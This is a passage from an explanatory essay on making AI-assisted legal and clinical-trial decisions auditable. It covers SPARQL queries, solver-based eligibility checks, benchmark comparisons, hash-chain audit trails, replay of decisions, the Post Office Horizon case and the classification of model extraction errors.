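The draft helps more with missing-data policies. A rule can check whether the original data contain a dose and supply a default if they don't. The software puts derived triples in a separate graph, so a reviewer can tell a default from a dose the model extracted, as long as nobody merges the graphs.

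Some systems produce text that only looks like a derivation. In the method of Nananukul and colleagues, a language model gives the final answer and writes out its reasoning. A second language model call then sorts the steps into six types, such as "fact lookup" and "apply rule". The researchers linked some of the steps back to the stored facts and rules, but a reviewer can't recompute the answer from the steps the way they can from Martin's five assertions.

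### Three queries

SPARQL is the standard language for searching a store of triples. A query is a pattern containing variables, and the software returns every combination of values that matches it. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is the newest draft, but version 1.1, from 2013, is still the official recommendation. The queries below use only features that both versions share and omit the opening lines that define abbreviations.

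They assume that each assertion is in its own named graph, here called an entry, and that the software has added further fields to each entry. The `:supports` field links an entry to a verdict if the entry belongs to at least one minimal set for that verdict. The `:words` field holds the quotation. All the cases except Martin's nod are invented.

**Why did the software classify Martin's nod as hearsay?**

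```
SELECT ?predicate ?object ?words
WHERE {
  ?entry :supports :verdict1 .
  GRAPH ?entry { :s1 ?predicate ?object }
  OPTIONAL { ?entry :words ?words }
}
```

| predicate | object | words |
|---|---|---|
| `rdf:type` | `:Statement` | "smiled and nodded when asked" |
| `rdf:type` | `:OutOfCourtStatement` | "by an officer on the scene" |
| `:hasAssertion` | `:a1` | "if he did so" |
| `:introducedForLegalIssue` | `:l1` | "On the issue of whether" |
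| `:provesTruthOfAssertion` | `:l1` | |

The query needs `OPTIONAL` because without it SPARQL returns only rows in which every variable has a value. The last row, which records the hardest legal judgment in the case, would disappear because the item contains no words about the purpose of the evidence. A lawyer who forgot the keyword would see only the assertions that have quotations.

**Which decisions rest on an imputed value?** Suppose the hospital adds a second missing-data policy, K2, to the six-month rule for kidney results, K1. Under K2, if the chart lists an anticoagulant without a dose, the dose is treated as more than preventive.

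```
SELECT ?case ?outcome ?policy
WHERE {
  ?entry :status :imputed ;
         :policy ?policy ;
         :supports ?verdict .
  ?verdict :case ?case ;
           :outcome ?outcome .
}
```

| case | outcome | policy |
|---|---|---|
| `:patient1` | "eligible" | `:K1` |
| `:patient4` | "ineligible" | `:K2` |

Patient 1 is the 61-year-old on apixaban, after the coordinator learned that the patient took the last tablet nine days earlier. Patient 4 took an anticoagulant recently, but the chart gives no dose. If a doctor objects to K2, this query finds the patients K2 excluded. The `:supports` line omits patients who were excluded for other reasons. For example, a 17-year-old with an old kidney result also has an imputed value on file, but doesn't appear because the patient is ineligible by age alone.

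**Which cases give similar wording opposite assertions?** This query also needs the model's original true-or-false answers, which the software must have kept.

```
SELECT ?case1 ?words1 ?case2 ?words2
WHERE {
  ?e1 :asks :OutOfCourtStatement ; :answer true ;
      :case ?case1 ; :words ?words1 .
  ?e2 :asks :OutOfCourtStatement ; :answer false ;
      :case ?case2 ; :words ?words2 .
  FILTER ( regex(?words1, "testified", "i") &&
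           regex(?words2, "testified", "i") )
}
```

| case1 | words1 | case2 | words2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `:case12` | "testified at the first trial" | `:case31` | "testified at an earlier trial" |
| `:case12` | "testified at the first trial" | `:case40` | "testified this morning" |

The first pair is a real inconsistency. Testimony from an earlier trial counts as out of court, so the answer in case 31 is wrong. Both answers in the second pair are correct, because the witness in case 40 spoke at the current trial. The filter compares only the wording, so a person still has to read the results. It returns both pairs, and it would miss a case that used "gave evidence" instead of "testified".

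Searching across cases also requires each statement to have a unique identifier. In their experiment, Sadowski and Chudziak loaded each item into a fresh store so that items could not affect one another. If someone later combined the files and both Martin's nod and Arthur's remark were called `s1`, the reasoner would treat them as a single statement with the properties of both. The hearsay rule could then fire on conditions from two different cases.

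None of this requires an ontology. Sadowski and Chudziak concede that a relational database could answer the same queries, and they attribute the traceability to the separate steps of their method rather than to OWL. The benefit they claim for OWL is that one set of tools covers the definitions, the rule and the results. A hospital that already keeps its trial data in a relational database could reasonably store its assertions there too.

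### Eligible on an assumption

VERDICT, the trial-matching system that marks values as observed, imputed or unresolved, replaces the ontology reasoner with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver determines whether a set of constraints, including numerical ones, can all be true together. VERDICT gives it the trial's criteria and the known facts about the patient, and the patient is ineligible only if these contradict one another.

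Let *A* mean that the invented patient is at least 18, *E* that the eGFR is at least 45, *R* that the patient took an anticoagulant in the past 7 days, and *P* that the dose was preventive. The trial's criteria are then

`A ∧ E ∧ (¬R ∨ P)`

The patient meets the age criterion, and meets the kidney criterion under policy K1. The result depends on what the record contains about the apixaban:

| Last tablet | Dose | Decision | What the solver assumes |
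|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | Unresolved | Eligible | Either no tablet in the past 7 days or a preventive dose |
| 9 days ago | Unresolved | Eligible | Nothing that matters |
| 4 days ago | Unresolved | Eligible | A preventive dose |
| 4 days ago | More than preventive, imputed under K2 | Ineligible | Nothing |

The first row shows the record before the coordinator's phone call, and the second shows it after. The last two rows show hypothetical cases in which the patient gave a different answer on the phone.

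*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* names each kind of assumption in the first three rows. In the third row the assumption is "forced" because a preventive dose is the only value that keeps the patient eligible. The coordinator should check it before anyone enrols the patient. In the first row the assumptions are "alternative" because either fact would be enough. The solver reports whichever combination it reaches first, so a different version might report another combination for the same decision. In the second row the dose is "inert" because it has no effect on the decision. The solver still gives it a value and lists it with the other assumptions, so a coordinator could phone the patient unnecessarily to check it.

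The patient in the last row is ineligible because they took the tablet four days ago, the dose was more than preventive, and the trial bans that combination. These three items cannot all be true if the patient is eligible. Such a conflicting set is called a minimal unsatisfiable core, and it serves the same purpose as a justification. The core here does not include age or kidney function.

VERDICT therefore reverses the hearsay system, where a positive verdict has a derivation and a negative one may reflect a missing fact. In VERDICT the negative verdict has the derivation, and "eligible" can mean only that nothing on file rules the patient out. This would be a poor basis for enrolment, but it is sensible for a first screening, because a wrongly included patient still has to see a doctor, while nobody may ever look again at a wrongly excluded one.

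### What would reverse the decision

To find pivotal conditions, VERDICT uses MaxSMT, the optimising form of the solver. The solver must satisfy hard constraints but may violate soft ones for a penalty. The trial's criteria are hard constraints, and each known fact about the patient is a soft constraint with a penalty of 1. For an ineligible patient, the solver searches for the fewest changes to these facts that would satisfy the criteria.

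In the last row of the table, two changes each have a penalty of 1. The patient would be eligible if the last tablet had been more than 7 days ago, or if the dose had been preventive. Changing the age or the kidney result would not help. MaxSMT returns only one lowest-penalty solution, so the hospital might tell the patient about the dose but not the date. The software could find the other solution by ruling out the first and running the solver again. This would take very little time, since the solver needed less than ten milliseconds for every patient–trial pair in one of the paper's two test sets.

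For an eligible patient, VERDICT does the reverse. It makes failure of the criteria the hard constraint, adds its own assumptions to the soft ones, and looks for the cheapest change that would exclude the patient. In the third row, where the solver assumed a preventive dose, the costs are as follows:

| Single change | Would it exclude the patient? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Age below 18 | Yes | 1 |
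| eGFR below 45 | Yes | 1 |
| More than a preventive dose | Yes | 1 |
| Last tablet more than 7 days ago | No | 1 |

The first three changes tie, so the solver can correctly name age as the pivotal condition. But the patient is 61 and cannot become 17, while the dose is an assumption that one phone call could disprove. The arithmetic treats documented facts and assumptions alike. VERDICT's written summary reduces this problem in practice because, for eligible patients, it describes the assumptions instead of the pivotal condition.

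Different weights would fix this more directly. If changing an observed fact had a weight of 10, an imputed value 3 and an assumption 1, the solver would return the dose as the lowest-weight change. Someone would have to choose those weights, and the record should include them because they determine what the hospital tells people about their cases.

Pivotal conditions can also help someone manipulate a record, because they show which entry to change. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* recommends that hospitals log and review any case in which someone amends a condition after the system has reported it as pivotal. If a coordinator learns that the dose excluded a patient and changes the entry to "preventive" ten minutes later, the change may be an honest correction, but it should still be checked. The paper also advises against presenting these conditions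 to patients as medical guidance, because a patient might delay treatment to qualify.

The solver guarantees that changing the conditions it reports will reverse the decision, but there is no such guarantee when a language model identifies the pivotal conditions itself. The solver's guarantee covers only the encoded criteria and stored facts, not the protocol and chart they came from.

The VERDICT researchers measured encoding errors by having a separate language model compare 348 encoded criteria from 40 trials with the original text. It judged 94.3% of the criteria fully correct. The faults included wrong nesting, mishandled negation and missing conditions. In at least four trials, the encoding also lost part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". That encoding would make a 70-year-old eligible, even though the derivation itself would contain no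 errors. In a separate analysis, encoding errors changed only 10 of 363 decisions.

### Does the reasoner make better decisions?

A language model that has extracted the assertions could also draw the conclusion. Sadowski and Chudziak tested whether it does this as well as a reasoner, giving each of their eleven models 94 items per task. In their scientific task, "method application", the question is whether a text describes a method being used for a particular task. The model answered directly in two conditions and extracted assertions first in four others. Those four varied whether the model or the reasoner drew the conclusion, and whether the prompt included paired predicates, such as "made out of court" and "made in court". The table gives average F1 scores in per cent.

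| Condition | Hearsay | Method application | Trial eligibility | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | 73.2 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.4 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Assertions, reasoner concludes | 75.9 | 88.9 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| The same, with paired predicates | 73.2 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 74.8 |
| Assertions, model concludes | 75.2 | 80.4 | 54.5 | 70.1 |
| The same, with paired predicates | 74.3 | 87.1 | 56.1 | 72.5 |

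Extracting assertions and then letting the model draw the conclusion produced worse results than not extracting them. With the reasoner, the average rose from 70.1 to 79.8. Sadowski and Chudziak explain that each extraction can introduce an error, and that letting the model make the final judgment adds another chance of error.

The reasoner raised scores by about 20 points on trial eligibility, the task where it does the least. The deciding predicate there is "follows from premise", so the reasoner in effect copies the model's own answer. It probably helped because, without it, the models often contradicted that answer when they had to state a conclusion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 76.2 with the reasoner and 36.6 without it, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 55.9 and 8.2. The result is a strong argument against letting a model's conclusion override its own record, though it is little evidence of the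 power of logic.

On hearsay, the reasoner's average advantage was 0.7 points, entirely because DeepSeek v3.2 scored almost 30 points higher with it. Seven of the eleven models did better when they drew the conclusion themselves, and without DeepSeek, the models' own conclusions would have averaged about two points higher than the reasoner's. Perhaps these seven models sometimes corrected for a wrong assertion and reached the right verdict. That would improve accuracy but weaken the audit trail, because the file would contain a correct verdict that does not follow from its assertions.

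The comparison with solved examples is also weaker than the overall figures suggest. The 4.6-point gain across all tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the gains on hearsay (2.8 points, p = 0.40) and eligibility (3.6 points, p = 0.10) were not. The evidence therefore comes mainly from method application, where the gain was 7.3 points. The overall test also treats the 33 model-task combinations as independent observations, although all the models answered the same items and several belong to the same family.

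Results varied widely by model. On hearsay, replacing solved examples with assertions and a reasoner raised o3's score by 17.2 points and lowered Claude 4.5 Haiku's by 16.1. The experiment dates from December 2025, and newer models may extract more accurately or contradict themselves less. A court or hospital would have to repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

### The cost of asking twice

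Paired predicates let a negative verdict rest on a stored fact instead of a missing one. For example, if the model must decide separately whether a statement was made in court, a finding that it was can support a "not hearsay" verdict.

With the reasoner, the pairs lowered the average F1 by 5 points, with losses of 10.3 points on eligibility, 2.8 on hearsay and 2.1 on method application. The system became more cautious about giving positive verdicts. The share of those verdicts that were correct rose from 79.4% to 81.2%, but the share of true cases it found fell from 84.7% to 74.2%. When the model drew its own conclusion instead, the pairs raised the average F1 by 2.4 points.

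For hearsay, a loss of 2.8 points might be acceptable in exchange for negative verdicts that a lawyer can check, and GPT-5.2 lost only 0.1. For eligibility, the loss looks too large, as GPT-5.2 fell from 76.7 to 50.7. Keeping the model's explicit "false" answers provides some of the same evidence without asking any question twice.

### Consistency with a written policy

Language models often depart from a written missing-data policy even when the prompt contains it, which supports leaving the last step to software. The table below shows how often two matchers in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reached the decision the policy required. LLMMATCH was the researchers' own prompt, and the one they call ZSPM came from an earlier study. Each matcher received progressively more help: first only the chart and criteria, then the policy as well, then a verified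 list of conditions with their known values, and finally a value for each gap, which a separate model call had filled in under the relevant policy.

| Matcher and model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Verified values added | Each gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMATCH, GPT-5 mini | 67.5% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| LLMMATCH, GPT-5 | 70.2% | 67.9% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| ZSPM, GPT-5 mini | 66.3% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 80.1% |
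| ZSPM, GPT-5 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 81.1% |

Putting the policy in the prompt made little difference, and LLMMATCH followed the policy slightly less often when the prompt included it. Even with every gap filled, neither matcher followed the policy reliably, and the larger model was hardly better than the smaller one. A solver would give the same decision to two patients with the same stored facts.

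This consistency depends on applying the same encoded rule to every patient, and not every system with a solver does so. VERDICT encodes each trial once and reuses the result, while a system called DLSC has a language model write new solver code for each case. With GPT-5 mini, DLSC reached an F1 of 0.700 on the 363 patient–trial pairs, compared with 0.776 for LLMMATCH, which uses no solver, and 0.828 for VERDICT. A reviewer of DLSC's decisions would also have to check a new version of the rule for every patient.

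## Keeping the record intact and replaying a decision

A reasoner can repeat an old decision only if it receives the same assertions and the same rule, so someone has to protect both from change. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from editing or deleting old ones. However, an administrator who controls the storage can often turn this restriction off, so the record also needs a way to reveal edits and deletions.

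### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a common function called SHA-256 and start the chain with the word "GENESIS":

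```
hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1, "GENESIS")
hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2, hash 1)
hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3, hash 2)
```

The apixaban patient's chain could look like this. The hashes are invented, and real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05, extraction step: "anticoagulant in the past 7 days" is unknown | GENESIS | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 16:30, coordinator: changed to false, "patient's report by telephone" | `7c1e` | `b940` |
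| 3 | 16:31, solver: eligible | `b940` | `2fd8` |

Suppose an employee later changes the reason in entry 2 to "pharmacy record", which sounds more reliable. An auditor can detect the change by recalculating the hash of entry 2, because the result is no longer `b940`. If the employee also replaces the hash stored in entry 2, it no longer matches the copy in entry 3.

The employee can get past this check by recalculating entry 3 too, which takes a fraction of a second and makes the whole chain consistent again. Deleting entry 3 also works, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor has a copy of an earlier hash from somewhere else. Their checking program returns the number of entries and the position of the first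 mismatch. If the last entry had been deleted, it would return a smaller number and no mismatch.

Someone outside the hospital therefore has to hold the latest hash. The hospital could send `2fd8` to the trial's sponsor every evening, or it could get a trusted timestamp from an independent authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock to the hash and signs both, without ever seeing the chart. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping and digital signatures for stronger protection, but their demonstration software has only the hash chain.

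If an authority signed `2fd8` at 18:00, all three entries existed by then in their present form. The signature doesn't prove that the coordinator phoned the patient at 16:30. The hospital's own computer supplied that time, and the coordinator could have written the entry at 17:55 without phoning anyone.

A chain is equally poor evidence that the record is complete. If the hospital ran the extraction step three times and logged only the answer it liked, the chain would have no gap. The hospital could also keep two chains, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever it preferred. Sending every hash to the same outsider would make it harder to hide a second chain. Logging each request before the model answers would help reveal discarded runs, because the log would show requests without answers.

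Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data, since removing an old entry breaks every link after it. The usual solution is to keep the sensitive text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that the hospital can delete the text later and still check the chain. A hash alone doesn't hide short values, however. If an assertion can only be true, false or unknown, anyone could calculate all three hashes to find the match. The software should therefore add random characters to the value before hashing it and delete those characters along with the text.

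### Who approved the software

A record of individual cases starts when the model reads a chart, so it can miss a cause of error that arose weeks earlier. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a system's whole life, from the choice of a model to its training, testing, use and repair. Software automatically records technical events, such as a test result or a new prompt. People record their decisions as approvals, waivers (which permit exceptions to the normal controls) or attestations (formal statements that, for example, a test was complete). Each decision has a named owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

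For the invented hospital, the trail before the patient's visit on December 2 might contain these events:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Evaluation | Prompt version 3 tested on 200 old charts, none of which mention anticoagulants |
| November 12 | Waiver | The research director allows use without an anticoagulant test until January 31 |
| November 13 | Approval | For one trial only, with a nurse reviewing every exclusion |
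| November 16 | Deployment | `model-20261101` with prompt version 3 |
| November 30 | Configuration change | Prompt version 4 replaces version 3 |

The patient's own record shows that the model used prompt version 4, but a reviewer needs the longer trail to learn that nobody tested or approved that version, and that the hospital knew it had no test for anticoagulants. The reviewer can also use the trail to find every other patient whose chart the model read after November 30.

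Software can enforce some of these steps. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system could require an approval on file before anyone deploys it. The hospital would need to require approval for prompt changes too, since its unapproved change came two weeks after deployment.

The order of events is still weak evidence of cause. If wrong exclusions became more common after November 30, the new prompt might be responsible, but so might a different mix of patients. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In one of their two hypothetical scenarios, doctors in a health system delayed follow-up after abnormal test results, often when an AI assistant had drafted the visit note. The trail would give investigators the assistant's version, prompts and approvals, but they would still have to read the charts. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether auditors investigate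 better with such a trail.

Their trail cannot replace the record of each case either. When a model is in use, their software stores a hash of each request and reply, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved chart is the one the model received, but it cannot be used to recover a lost chart.

Events inside the company that supplies the model are the hardest to include in the trail. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a supplier could publish signed references to entries in its own log, with version names and hashes but no confidential content. A hospital can ask for these references in a contract. Without them, the hospital's trail has only the name the supplier gave the model.

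### Running the rule again

Replay means loading the stored assertions and running the rule on them again. For Martin's nod, the five assertions and the short hearsay rule should give "hearsay" today and in 25 years. If they don't, either someone has changed the record or part of it is missing. Replay tests only whether the decision follows from the assertions, so if a patient was excluded because the extraction step produced a dose that wasn't in the source text, every replay will exclude the patient again.

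Even this step can go wrong if the hospital freezes too little. A rule about "the past 7 days" needs a date to count back from. If the software takes that date from the computer's clock, a replay next year will calculate that the patient took their last tablet a year ago. Ontologies cause a similar problem because they can import definitions from a web address, and whoever runs the site may have changed them since the original decision.

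### Having the model read the text again

Re-extraction starts earlier, by sending the source text to a language model again, and it may produce different assertions. Some of the variation occurs between runs of the same model. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the word with the highest score, but the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate the scores, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A company that hosts a model processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order. If "true" and "false" have almost the same score, the change can reverse the answer. After one different word, the rest of the reply may differ too.

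In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models which side should win, using 500 questions from real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero. Those models are now old, and the questions were hard and covered a whole dispute. The questions in an extraction step are narrower. "Was it made out of court?" will probably get a steadier answer than "Does it go to prove the truth of what it asserts?", which requires more judgment.

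A consistent answer can also be wrong. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues took the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed and ran each one ten more times. The model got none of the 70 answers right. A hospital that treated agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have fully trusted all seven wrong answers.

By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the 70 failures suggest a success rate of at most about 4% per attempt, and at that rate a model would get four or more of the seven cases right about once in 10,000 tries. Something had changed, perhaps the model itself or its default settings, and customers could not tell which.

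Simpson and colleagues give more prominence to GPT-5.4, which rose from 96.6% to 100% on their insurance cases over the same period, with the same prompt and test software. This is weaker evidence of a silent change, because the rise comes from only two answers out of 58, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. Simpson and colleagues also have a commercial reason to stress the instability of language models. Still, the results for Opus 4.6 are hard to explain without a change on the provider's side.

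Both models improved, but an improvement causes the same problem for an audit as a decline. An applicant whom the model rejected in March might pass in April, and the later run would not show how the March model reached its answer. Simpson and colleagues have published their cases and test scripts, but nobody can repeat the March test unless the provider makes the March version of Opus 4.6 available again. They also withdrew one of their earlier findings, on how a model's reasoning effort affects its accuracy, after a more carefully recorded test failed to reproduce it.

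A dated model name gives some protection against silent changes, but providers eventually withdraw old models. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy of it, together with the software and a note of the hardware. Re-extraction after many years could use the same model only under this arrangement.

For these reasons, re-extraction is better for checking how stable an assertion is than for reconstructing an old decision. The reviewer should compare the two sets of assertions, ignoring differences in how the reasons are worded. The reviewer can then run the reasoner on the new set to see whether any difference would change the decision. If ten runs on the apixaban note gave six answers of "true" and four of "false", the note probably doesn't settle the question, and a person should decide it. The reviewer should record the new answers as later entries, with their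 own date and model name, because they are evidence about a different run.

### What to freeze

| Item | For replay | For re-extraction | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions and their statuses | Yes | For comparison | Nobody can apply the rule to the same facts |
| Rule, ontology and imported files | Yes | Yes, because the prompts use the descriptions | A definition changes on a website |
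| Missing-data policy and treatment of unresolved values | Yes | Yes, if the model applies the policy | The same gap leads to a different decision |
| Reasoner or solver, with its version and settings | Yes | No | A new version reports different assumptions |
| Date from which the rule counts | Yes | Yes | "The past 7 days" means the wrong week |
| Source text exactly as the model received it | No | Yes | A new file converter drops a line of the chart |
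| Prompts, model name and settings | No | Yes | The model answers a different question |
| The model's complete reply | No | For comparison | Explicit "false" answers disappear |
| The model itself and the software that runs it | No | Yes, where possible | The provider changes or withdraws it |

The first five items are small and cost little to store. A hospital can test whether it has kept enough of them by replaying a few decisions on a computer disconnected from the internet and from its live systems. If a replay fails, staff can still find the missing file, which may be impossible ten years later.

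### Horizon

The British Post Office's prosecutions of postmasters show how much harm a trusted record can do. The Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. From 1999 it prosecuted postmasters for theft and fraud when Horizon showed shortfalls at their branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015.

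In December 2019, after a group of postmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate.

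A hash chain would not have exposed the software errors. If a bug had created a false shortfall of £2,000, the chain would have preserved that figure, and an auditor would have found the record intact. The chain could have helped with the remote changes, but only if someone independent of Fujitsu had held the hashes and each entry had named the person who made it. If a Fujitsu employee had added a transaction under the postmaster's user name, the chain would have preserved the wrong name.

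A record of known faults would have been more useful to the defence. Fujitsu kept one, but the prosecuted postmasters did not get to see it. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, points out that people in their position could not know which documents to ask for. Ojewale and colleagues describe a lifecycle trail that would include incidents and repairs. They also raise, but do not solve, the problem that the organisation under suspicion would normally control access to it.

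### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made the postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called the section useless, and Parliament repealed it two years later. Since the repeal took effect, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mayer Brown notes that a similar requirement in civil law ended in 1995, but no presumption replaced it.

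The main argument for the presumption is that it avoids the need to prove the obvious in court. Nearly every prosecution now involves a phone, a camera or a database. The government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) warns that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could delay cases, and mentions that digital evidence is used in rape and fraud trials. It also attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

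The Law Commission had expected the presumption to be easy to rebut, because it thought a defendant who knew nothing about the machine might need to offer very little evidence before the prosecution had to prove that it worked. Bentham's Gaze argues that Horizon proved this wrong. A bug can look exactly like normal operation, so a postmaster saw only an unexplained shortfall. It also argues that all large programs contain errors, so asking whether one is "working correctly" has no simple yes or no answer. This position seems stronger, because a right to rebut the presumption is of little use to someone who cannot inspect the system, and the party holding the documents is more likely to disclose them if it risks losing the evidence by withholding them.

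Reformers also propose limiting delay by requiring proof only when someone raises a reasonable challenge. Bentham's Gaze proposes that the party relying on the computer first disclose its records of known bugs, audits, security and changes to the system. A closer examination would follow only if those records revealed a problem or were inadequate. A lifecycle trail for the hospital's classifier would already contain most of the records required for the first disclosure.

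AI makes the presumption harder to apply. If a prosecutor offered an assertion that a language model had extracted from a chart, the software could have worked as intended and still misread the note. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in law enforcement, distinguishes rule-based systems, semi-automated systems and complex probabilistic AI, and proposes matching scrutiny to the type of system. Under that scheme, a classifier that combines a language model with a reasoner would need two levels of scrutiny. A court could accept the reasoner's step with little more than a replay, but it would need evidence of how accurately the model reads charts.

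Attempts at reform have mostly stalled. The government asked for expert evidence in January 2025. Early in 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill instead. One amendment debated in February, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces, would have brought back section 69. A narrower amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and other computer evidence if they were satisfied it was reliable.

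Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, said in remarks also on Parallel Parliament that the prevalence of computer evidence was a reason not to leave it "above the law". She was replying to opponents who had argued that it was too common for the law to change. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about other countries. According to his account on Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. His summary is too short to show how demanding these rules are in practice, but it weakens the claim that any such requirement would halt trials.

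Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her March amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules. Baroness Kidron called that plan a "quick fix". In the part of the debate published on Parallel Parliament, she asked how a defendant could dispute an error without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

The resulting plan keeps the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee then approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda*, the changes are meant to encourage compliance with conditions already in the law.

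One of those conditions, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a machine's output depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. For the apixaban patient, it would cover what the doctor wrote in the chart. It would help much less if a language model misread an accurate note, because the machine would have made the mistake.

The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not include even this modest change. Most of the rules took effect on October 5, and they do not amend the part on hearsay, where the committee had placed its proposal. A defendant in England who disputes a classifier's output therefore still has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the software worked.

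## Checking the stored assertions against the source

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the apixaban entry, and a replay can show that the decision follows from it. Neither shows whether the entry is true, so somebody has to compare it with what the doctor wrote in the chart. How much work this takes depends on the kind of mistake the model made.

### Four kinds of extraction error

An invented fact has no basis in the source. If the extraction step stores "at a preventive dose" as false for the apixaban patient, the entry will have no quotation, or a quotation that doesn't mention a dose. A misread fact comes from a real passage but has the wrong value, as when the model stores "testified at an earlier trial" as a statement made in court.

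A reviewer can catch invented and misread facts by reading each entry beside its quotation, as long as the surrounding lines are also visible. An entry that quotes only "apixaban" can look convincing even when the full line is "apixaban discussed, patient declined". Software can check that the quoted words occur at the stated position, which catches made-up quotations but not misunderstood ones.

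A missed fact is much harder to find. Suppose page 40 of another patient's chart mentions an anticoagulant injection at a different clinic, and the model overlooks it. The file will contain either "anticoagulant in the past 7 days: false" without a quotation or no entry at all, just like the file of a patient who took no anticoagulant. A query can list every answer that lacks a quotation, but most of those answers will be right, and nothing in the store distinguishes the wrong ones, so somebody has to reread the chart.

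The last kind may not be an error. The model's reading of "last week" as November 23–29 is defensible, but another careful reader could have chosen November 22–28. Legal texts produce many such cases. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), models sorted the arguments in court decisions by type, and legal experts considered about half of the misclassifications in two of the hardest categories reasonable. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels a precedent "criticised" when the reference label is "disagreed with". The benchmark counts this as an error, although the model's label correctly reflects the later court's negative view.

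An audit needs a separate code for defensible readings. Counting them all as errors would make the model look worse than it is, and counting them all as correct would hide from a lawyer the entries most worth arguing about.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a usable procedure for sorting disagreements, developed for models that check claims against documents. A language model first flags examples in which the reference label looks doubtful or the case ambiguous. Two annotators then read the reasoning of the model under test and record a model error only if both agree that the reasoning is wrong and neither sees anything debatable. This left 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous examples. Because the procedure selects doubtful cases, that ratio would not hold for a random sample, but it shows how misleading a simple count of disagreements can be.

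### Right verdicts on wrong records

Suppose the extraction step gets each of the five hearsay predicates right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that all five are right is

`0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774`

so about 77% of the files contain no mistake.

The verdict can be right more often than that. Take Arthur's remark in English about the bank robbery, where only one condition is false, because nobody offers the remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank. The correct verdict is "not hearsay", and the reasoner reaches it unless the model marks all five conditions as true. For that to happen, the model must get the false condition wrong and the four true ones right:

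`0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041`

The verdict is therefore right in about 96% of such cases. Since only 77% of the files are free of mistakes, about 19% of the right verdicts come with at least one wrong assertion.

| Conditions that are truly false | Verdict right | All five assertions right | Right verdicts with a wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hearsay) | 77% | 77% | 0% |
| One | 96% | 77% | 19% |
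| Two | 99.8% | 77% | 22% |

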